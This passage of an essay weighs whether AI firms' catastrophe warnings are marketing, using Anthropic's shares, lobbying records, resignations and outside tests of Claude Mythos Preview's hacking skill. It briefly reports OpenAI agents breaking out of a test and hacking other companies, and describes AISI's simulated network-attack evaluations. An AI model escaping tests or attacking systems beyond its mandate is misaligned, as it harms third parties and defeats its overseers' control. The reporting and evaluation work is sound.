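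Investors may nevertheless have liked the delay. They might have thought that safer models would sell better to businesses, that a company able to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead, or that stricter rules would favour Anthropic. They could believe any of these without thinking that danger makes AI valuable. Amodei had said the delay was not a response to any particular incident, so the announcement contained little new information about what the models could do. If it did raise the price, it was because investors valued the promise of restraint. Gary Marcus said in June that he suspected talk of a slowdown was meant to reassure a hostile public, and a price rise would fit that suspicion better than the idea that warnings of danger raise share prices.

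The next big rise, of 8.3% on 3 December, also coincided with a warning about capability. *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (finanzen.at, 2026) attributed the rise partly to Anthropic's research on cryptography, which had seemed more important after America's National Security Agency issued a warning about encryption. It also credited analysts' ratings and the MSCI index. But American agencies were also saying that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Because the warning and the reassurance came at about the same time, we can't tell from the price which one investors were responding to.

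With a year or so of trading data, researchers could run a much better test. They could collect every public warning by Anthropic's executives, including the forgotten ones. People who can't see the share price could then sort the warnings into claims about capability and calls for restraint, and the researchers could compare the average abnormal return after each kind.

### Why a high valuation proves little

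Critics sometimes point to the valuation itself rather than daily price movements. Anthropic has warned about AI since it was founded, and at the close on 3 December it was worth well over $1 trillion. But its business was also growing fast. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to WGCU. Investors could value such a company highly even if they had never read Amodei's warnings.

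We can't know how much the warnings added to Anthropic's share price, because we can't compare it with an otherwise identical company that kept quiet about danger. OpenAI and SpaceX have different products, customers and management, and their leaders have also given warnings.

The warnings and the valuation may also have a common cause. If Anthropic's models are becoming very powerful, customers will pay more for them, and people who work on them will have more reason to worry. Warnings and share prices would then rise together even if no investor bought shares because of the warnings. They would also rise together if the critics were right that the warnings attract money, so we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is true.

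## Who in AI gains from alarm, and who from reassurance?

An AI laboratory, the company that sells it chips and a researcher who has just resigned from it have different things to gain. Critics who call AI warnings marketing often overlook this and speak of "the industry" as if everyone in it made money the same way. Most could profit from either alarm or reassurance, depending on the audience. In the table, alarm means saying that AI may cause a catastrophe, and reassurance means saying that it probably won't.

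| Group | What alarm can bring | What reassurance can bring | What some of them have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | A name for power and for caution, worried recruits, rules that suit them | Calm customers and regulators, freedom to keep building | Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown in September 2026 |
| Chipmakers | Orders from governments afraid of falling behind | Orders from everyone else | Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismisses doomsday scenarios |
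| Large technology companies | Rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Public acceptance of their products and data centres | Most of their leaders dismissed or avoided the subject in 2023 and 2024 |
| Investors | Higher valuations, if buyers take danger as a sign of power | Higher valuations, if buyers fear bans and lawsuits | Some early backers of Anthropic also pay for AI safety work |
| Safety charities | Donations and influence | Good relations with laboratories and their shareholders | Several campaign for a halt |
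| Academic critics | Little, unless they study catastrophe themselves | Attention for deflating the companies' claims | Many say present harms matter more |
| Departing employees | An audience, and work with charities | Former colleagues' goodwill, and the value of any shares they keep | Jacob Coxon said his former employer was acting irresponsibly |

Safety charities have more mixed financial incentives than critics usually allow. Donors pay to fight a danger only if they believe in it, so a charity that announced the danger was over would lose money. American charities list their senior officers' pay in public tax filings, which are better evidence for this argument than the salary estimates in the Mechanize dispute. But a charity's interests also depend on the source of its donors' money. The LessWrong page *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* lists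 Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have also been leading donors to AI safety, among Anthropic's early investors.

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, organised a public attack on Anthropic. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as saying that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the attack but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. He didn't name the groups, so outsiders can't check his claim. If he is right, these groups gain from alarm about AI and from reassurance about Anthropic.

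Academic critics can have a stake in reassurance even if no company pays them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes and given too little attention to harm from existing chatbots, and that it used a "veneer of safety" in its marketing. A scholar known for such arguments would lose some standing if the catastrophes began to look likely. Like an executive's shares, that stake is not a reason to think the person who holds it is wrong.

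### The worry before the companies

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell their products, because people worried about it before there was anything to sell. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, supports this with a year-by-year account of her own life. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why his plan of worrying about AI was a good one. The next year she stayed with people who shared his concern, and spent much of a few months there arguing with them. There seemed to be about twenty of them in that part of the San Francisco Bay Area, and many more who commented on blogs.

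DeepMind, now part of Google, began in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2014, most people around Grace thought the risks from AI were at least a decade away, and she was studying whether people can usefully prepare for a danger that early. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

Grace has made her career in this field, so someone could accuse her of profiting from alarm. That would hardly matter here, because anyone can check the dates of the conferences, books and surveys she mentions.

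Her account disproves the claim that executives invented the worry, but they could still be exploiting it. One reader commented under the post, "Is it being "used" for that? I can't immediately say no!" Another argued that executives want to talk about superintelligence and can hardly do so without mentioning its risks. Warnings also suit them, the reader added, because they imply that AI will be worth the investment without sounding self-serving. The reader doubted that many leaders would talk this way if it only hurt their companies, but acknowledged another possible explanation, which is that people who expect AI to change everything are the most likely both to found AI companies and to fear the technology.

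### Sam Altman's changing message

In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's founding, Altman warned that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. He added that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June, while setting up the company, he said publicly that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies."

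Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman two-faced for speaking to Congress in May 2023 about concerns such as disinformation without mentioning extinction. But two weeks later, on 30 May, he publicly signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, as did Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023), so he can't have been trying to hide the idea from legislators.

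He did grow calmer afterwards. In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", mentioned only one drawback of AI, a significant change in labour markets. Two years later he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Altman's warnings were milder in front of lawmakers than on his blog. That doesn't fit the simplest theory of regulatory capture well, because an executive who raises alarm to get favourable rules should be most alarming in front of the people who write them. A critic can answer that Altman didn't need to warn of extinction to ask for such rules. He was proposing that a government body license AI companies, which opponents said could give a few of them a monopoly, and disinformation may have seemed a more respectable reason for licensing than extinction.

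The marketing theory works better for the years up to 2024. A small company with no product needs a dramatic story more than a rich one does, so Altman's alarm should have faded as OpenAI grew, and it did. But it would also have faded if he had changed his mind after seeing that ChatGPT mostly did what users asked, or if investors and lawyers had told him to be careful. His return to alarm in 2026, when OpenAI already had plenty of attention, is harder for the theory to explain. A critic who attributes the alarm, the calm and the second alarm to self-interest has to say what changed in Altman's interests each time, because otherwise the theory would fit anything he said.

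### Which executives warn

In 2023 and 2024, most leaders of the companies with the most AI to sell avoided or dismissed talk of extinction. If such talk were good for the AI business in general, these companies would be expected to have raised it most. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea overhyped in 2018. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation without answering the question.

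There were exceptions. Elon Musk has warned of extinction for more than a decade. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that humanity might one day lose control of the technology. No leader of Meta signed. Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* notes that LeCun, then at Meta, had recently said AI researchers' most common reaction to prophecies of doom was "face palming".

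One episode suggests why the larger companies held back. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and brought Facebook researchers to help persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world by pushing into AI. So at least one executive with a lot of money at stake thought that alarm was bad for business.

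Critics can defend a narrower version of the marketing theory. Meta and Microsoft earn their money from established products and have good reason to seem safe, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise billions on the promise of something that didn't yet exist. This version is plausible and explains the pattern about as well as sincerity does. But it gives up the claim that the warnings are a strategy of the whole technology industry, most of which was offering reassurance.

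By September 2026 the division was less clear. Microsoft executives joined calls for some sort of pause, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the company published a code of conduct promising that its models "will never resist human interruption, correction, or shutdown". Huang called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded. He lost his job at Nvidia that November, but the company soon reinstated him, according to Dotson (2026) in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*.

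Huang's financial interest in reassuring people is easier to see than Amodei's in alarming them. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company competing to build AI, and its shares fell when other executives asked for a slowdown. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his stake in Anthropic should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason, probably by more, though people who cite Huang against Amodei rarely do.

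### Lobbying on AI safety bills

If the capture theory is right, a company that raises alarm to obtain regulation should support the legislation when it comes, at least if the rules would hurt its competitors more than itself.

| Measure | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
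| SB 53, California, 2025 (now law) | Anthropic supported it |
| RAISE Act, New York | The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted it |
| Rules for independent auditors, California, 2026 (now law) | OpenAI announced its support at about the time the governor signed |
| National rules, 2026 | OpenAI called for mandatory requirements. Anthropic circulated a draft bill |

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt at binding safety rules for the most advanced AI. Anthropic objected to the state dictating precautions in advance, and wanted the bill to focus on making companies pay for catastrophes that had happened. Critics said this meant doing nothing until it was too late. Legislators accepted some of the changes, and on 21 August 2024 Amodei wrote to the governor that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain, according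 to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The governor vetoed the bill.

OpenAI and Google, whose leaders had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, opposed the first strong regulation on offer. This counts against the view that the leaders signed in order to be regulated, and also against the view that they signed out of fear, since frightened leaders might have accepted even a flawed bill.

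SB 53 was milder. Large developers would have to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were already doing much of this, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、米カリフォルニア州のAI規制法案「SB 53」を支持* (2025), and the bill exempted start-ups and smaller firms. Five weeks after Anthropic endorsed it, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). But the exemption made the bill a poor way to drive out smaller competitors.

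The Center for AI Safety makes nearly the opposite complaint, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). It says Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would restrict its plans. This explanation fits the record better than Sacks's. Most companies do the same, and the explanation doesn't depend on a scheme to frighten the public.

The best evidence for the complaint is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to a few congressional offices in 2026. After the draft leaked, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that it overrode more state law and had weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise proposed that summer. He concluded that Anthropic feared a government that might enforce rules against it more than a government that couldn't enforce rules against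 anyone.

Charlie Bullock, whom Zvi quotes, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" but weaker than FRONTIER in important ways. He defended its weakest parts, on writing new rules and shutting models down in an emergency, by arguing that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse such powers. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this, since it was in a legal battle with the White House over restrictions on military use of its models, according to The National.

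Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong national standard. He promised to make the states' remaining role clearer. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi answered that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it, so legislators will infer from a weak draft that weak rules are enough. The dispute is a good reason to read Anthropic's proposals sceptically, but both men assume that advanced AI needs regulating.

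OpenAI's recent support for regulation is hard to interpret. In September 2026 it asked for mandatory national requirements, after some of its own AI agents had gone rogue, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It had less to lose by then, because the incidents had already made new rules more likely. It had even less to lose from its announcement on California's auditors, because the bill was becoming law anyway.

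### Resignations

People in every group in the table can make claims at little cost, so giving up money is stronger evidence of what they believe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to The New York Times. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take back shares employees had already earned, and he has since made a career of forecasting AI's dangers, but he couldn't have counted on either when he refused.

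Such agreements also make the silence of other former employees hard to interpret, since they may be unworried or may have signed one. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, says that Anthropic also put concealed clauses of this kind in severance agreements, and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for doing so.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. To work out what this cost him, outsiders would need to know which shares he gave up and which he kept. But he said he was leaving the AI industry altogether, so he wasn't exchanging one laboratory's salary for another's.

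His accusations are also evidence of whether the warnings are sincere. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He could have damaged Anthropic more by saying that his colleagues privately laughed at their own warnings, but he said the reverse. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, publicly agreed with him: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." A year earlier, the technology journalist Albergotti had written that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it".

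This testimony is evidence against strategic exaggeration, but hardly any against motivated reasoning. People who believe that AI could kill everyone, and that they are the most careful people building it, have a reason to do well-paid work they enjoy. They may also have persuaded one another over years of working together.

Even a hostile resignation can be useful to the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that both laboratories treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Former insiders don't all warn about the same thing. Sarah Shoker,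 who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the Associated Press report that the talk had turned to existential risk again while armies were already using AI to kill people.

### Pauses, a postponed listing and a broken promise

OpenAI stopped training new models for a time in 2026, after a swarm of its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. When the Associated Press asked what the laboratories stood to gain from alarm, OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned the pause. Pausing slows a company down in a race, but continuing may hurt it more after its software has hacked others, because the victims can sue and a second attack would look negligent in court. Even an executive who thought extinction was nonsense would have had good reason to stop. The pause is therefore evidence that OpenAI took rogue hacking agents seriously, but much weaker evidence of its views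 on superintelligence.

A pause also costs a laboratory less than one might expect. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that a laboratory can keep serving customers with its existing models while it trains no new ones. OpenAI also soon ended its pause.

A pause that no accident or lawyer had forced would be better evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, comes closer, since Amodei said it wasn't a response to any particular incident. But critics had spent the month attacking the company's safety record, and answering them may have been worth more to the company than the six weeks it lost.

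Altman's decision not to sell shares in 2026 may benefit OpenAI, though it also looks like a sacrifice, because a company that waits for a calmer market may get a better price. In September he called it an "ill-advised moment" for an offering, but OpenAI had reportedly been leaning towards a delay since June, well before the September warnings.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if competitors carried on. Keeping that promise could have cost it a great deal, and Exame reports that Anthropic dropped it in the February 2026 version. The company now says it will consider a delay if it is ahead of its rivals and thinks its progress would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to publish risk reports every three to six months.

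Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise, quoted by Futurism, was that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that had never believed in the danger would drop such a promise once it became expensive, but so might one that believed in it and thought its competitors were reckless. The change is a good reason to trust Anthropic's promises less, but a much weaker reason to disbelieve its warnings.

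### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that people may be unable to control self-improving AI and that it could give a few of them too much power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

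*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists three more specific charges from *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's announcement accompanying the statement. Two concern the February policy and the lobbying. The third is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told The National that the company's leaders warn in public of extinction within a decade, "but in private, they are pedal to the metal".

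Anthropic's message to investors was hardly private, since Mint found it in the company's SEC filing. The filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The two messages also don't contradict each other, because a technology can give its owner an advantage and endanger everyone else. Tegmark therefore has a stronger case against Anthropic's conduct than against its honesty.

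Many of the more than 80 signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though he left in 2025 to invest in AI safety research. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which has been in disputes over training AI on books. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, says the safety charities on the list also want power, and cites MIRI's proposal for an international agreement to gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor their use.

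The signatories don't agree about the danger. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. According to Dellinger, he worries that Anthropic will lock others into safety requirements, and he blamed the company, without any public evidence, for Huang's departure from Nvidia. Marcus doubts that language models can lead to superintelligence, and said his concerns weren't limited to Anthropic. Signatures alone don't show what the novelists, lawyers and mathematicians on the list think AI will do. They could reject the company's conduct because they fear extinction, or because they dislike any one company having so much power.

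But several of those who signed plainly think the danger is real:

- Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Exame that if he is right, "there will be no survivors", whichever company gets there first.
- Tegmark warned prospective shareholders that they would be risking the lives of their loved ones.
- Hendrycks had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed.
- Maxime Fournes, chief executive of the campaign group PauseAI, wants AI development to stop.

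These four distrust Anthropic and share its fear, and the two positions are consistent. Soares and Yudkowsky were warning about smarter-than-human AI long before Anthropic existed. Their belief never depended on the company's word, so doubting that word doesn't weaken it. If anything, distrust makes them more worried, because they think that people who won't keep their promises control a dangerous technology.

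Fournes's position is harder to defend. In June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it might lose control of future models, he treated the warning as evidence, asking in PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, "What does this tell us? That AI is safe?" Five months later he signed a statement accusing the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. He can hold both views if he means that Anthropic exaggerates its caution but is truthful about the technology. But if he thinks the warnings themselves help sell shares, he should give them less weight than he did in June and rely on reasons for alarm that don't come from Anthropic.

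## How can the technical case be judged apart from the motives?

A company's warning can contain reasons for alarm that don't depend on the company's word. One announcement may include a test result that a stranger could repeat, a guess about next year, a request to lawmakers and some sales copy. Someone who rejects it all because the company profits will lose the test result, and someone who accepts it all because the test held up has also accepted the sales copy. It is better to take the announcement apart first:

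1. Split the warning into statements about what the technology does now, forecasts, policy requests and praise for the product.
2. For each part, ask how much rests on the speaker's word, who else can check it, and what result would count against it.
3. Apply the discount for motive only to what rests on the speaker's word.

People often forget to ask what result would count against a claim. If none would, listeners have nothing to check and can only take the speaker's word, however technical the claim sounds. A finding may rest entirely on the company's word in April but hardly at all by September, once other people have repeated it, and the company's motives then give less reason to doubt it. Critics' replies need to be tested in the same way, because "this is marketing" often comes with a technical claim, such as that cheaper models can do the same thing.

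### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into software or damage it, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

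Within days, critics accused Anthropic of marketing. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who said the world had to take the threat seriously but that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos of the start-up Corridor also thought AI hackers were a real threat, but he mocked the company's "marketing schtick" of using cute cartoons to present a product too dangerous to use. The security researcher Bruce Schneier went further in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, arguing that many smaller models were just as capable.

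Part of the argument was over whether withholding the model cost Anthropic money. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the commentator Wiblin, who thought the model could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay replies that Wiblin gave no source, and that the model may not have been ready, in which case the announcement would have built excitement before a share sale at little cost. Neither side had the figures to settle this, and settling it wouldn't show what the model could do.

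The announcement contains all four kinds of statement:

| Part | What Anthropic said | Who else can check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts | The model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled humans | Software maintainers and outside testers | Maintainers reject most of the flaws, or the model fails outsiders' tests |
| Forecasts | Such abilities will soon spread, and the fallout could be severe | Anyone, later | Other developers don't catch up, or they do and little harm follows |
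| Policy requests | America and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI | Anyone who can weigh the costs | A lead turns out to do little for software security |
| Praise | The model has the highest scores yet on a range of coding tasks | Customers and rivals | Rivals match it on tests that Anthropic didn't choose |

### What the UK institute found

Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network, on which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding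 in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute had made the test easier than a real attack. Its staff told the model to attack and gave it access to a network with no active defenders or defensive tools. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary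 computer systems and never reached the equipment.

In May the institute tested a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had improved. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success in the industrial simulation, which no model had finished before, is better evidence. AISI adds that its results don't show how fast progress will continue, when AI will reach a given level of ability, or how these skills would work against real-world defended systems. But it also limited the computing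 available to each attempt, and expects that the models would have done better with more.

Marcus had made some of the same points in April in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He said that the tests were run with a protective barrier called a sandbox switched off, which made the model's job easier than it would be in real life. He also said that open-weights models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least on a simplified version of the task, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. These objections would be just as strong if Anthropic had no financial motive. Marcus also felt that "we were played", which may be true but doesn't strengthen his technical objections.

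### What the people who maintain the software found

Software maintainers can check whether the reported flaws are real. In April Anthropic gave details of three that maintainers had already fixed, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Any change to the document changes the code, so when Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the document existed by April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards, but outsiders can't tell whether a finding is correct until Anthropic publishes the document.

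Mozilla's experience with Firefox supported Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that one release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, after an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on both scans, but it had little reason to invent vulnerabilities in its own browser. The two numbers are weaker evidence of how much better the new model was, because the second scan may have covered more code or taken more effort.

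The developers of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of phones, cars and servers, had a very different experience. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his colleagues spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws any better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

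Stenberg pointed out that he could speak for only one program, and that earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. His result and Mozilla's are compatible, because the number of flaws a good tool finds depends on how many earlier searches missed. But neither result shows how the model would do on typical software.

In May, Anthropic published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the model's own estimate, 6,202 of its findings were of high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities and 62.4% were as serious as estimated. Anthropic calculated from these results that it was on course to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same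 rate, which may be wrong if the firms started with the most promising ones.

By then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In June, Schneier (2026) called the data fishy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and said it was a big problem that the company withheld details and just said "trust us". Anthropic was following a long-standing convention of giving users about 90 days to update before anyone publishes a flaw. This was a good reason to withhold details, but it didn't make the claims any easier to check, so in June it was still right to discount most of Anthropic's numbers because of its financial motive.

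Several months later, Anthropic updated its public list of findings, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared it with the company's claims. The list included 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202, although Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If maintainers downgraded the 6,202 findings that Claude had rated serious in May at the same rate, about 3,500 would still be rated serious, before removing any false alarms.

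Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real, because the list showed 245 withdrawn and only 202 fixed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the withdrawn findings were 9% of those listed, close to the 8.6% implied by Anthropic's claim, and more than 2,000 others were still waiting for an answer. Withdrawing a report is also usually quicker than repairing software, so the early numbers may overstate the share of mistakes.

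In November, curl's developers received another batch of reports from Anthropic, which didn't say which model had produced them. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the batch listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The developers accepted five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but most overstated it, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

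Outsiders confirmed that Anthropic's models find many real flaws and that Mythos Preview can attack weakly defended networks. They also found that the severity ratings were too high, which suits a company selling a powerful model. This doesn't show that anyone exaggerated on purpose, since the ratings came from the model.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was uniquely capable is much weaker, but that isn't reassuring. If Schneier is right that smaller models are just as good, Anthropic loses a selling point, and anyone who can download one of those models already has the same ability. Stenberg rejected the marketing but accepted much of the danger. He wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws, and that projects which don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first.

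### The forecasts, the requests and the praise

Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would soon spread came true quickly, when GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step attack in May. The forecast that the fallout "could be severe" is much harder to test, because it gives no date or amount of damage, and a year without severe fallout wouldn't contradict it. Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partner companies, predicted "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected to AI agents during 2026, which is easier to prove wrong because it has a deadline.

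Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security vendors and companies' own security chiefs have a rational incentive to stress the worst case. Martin said organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's forecast because of the company's motive should therefore be careful about treating forecasts from its partners and customers as independent support.

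Readers can judge the policy request without trusting Anthropic. Someone could accept that all the reported flaws are real and still deny that America needs a decisive lead in AI, perhaps because they would prefer a treaty or think that funding overworked maintainers would do more good.

The praise for Mythos Preview rested partly on a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of test problems. It scored 83.1%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, considered this solid, incremental progress rather than a nightmarish leap, and warned that developers can tune models to pass such tests. The scores also mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6. Since people can agree on the scores and still describe the gain differently, it helps to check the scores first.

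### GPT-2 in 2019

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus argues that Anthropic was repeating an old routine he calls "scare, hype, release". In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and send spam. Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic, who then worked at OpenAI, helped write the announcement. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy.

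The factual part of OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was true, and anyone could get an idea of the model's fluency from the small version. The alarming part was a forecast that people would misuse the model, which didn't come true in the nine months that OpenAI watched. But the forecast was broadly right about later models. For example, Anthropic mentions in its May report on Mythos that software maintainers face a deluge of low-quality bug reports written by AI.

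The warning about Mythos Preview was easier to test, because much of it concerned what the model could already do. AISI could test those abilities with a simulated network and some computing time, whereas in 2019 people had to wait to see what spammers would do. Marcus's comparison is a reason to give less weight to forecasts by people who have been wrong before, but not to doubt test results that others have repeated.

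Marcus, like Newport, treats the wider release of a Mythos model in June, with added guardrails, as a sign that the danger was never serious. The release would support that conclusion if outsiders showed that the guardrails were easy to bypass and little harm followed anyway.

### Evidence that only the companies hold

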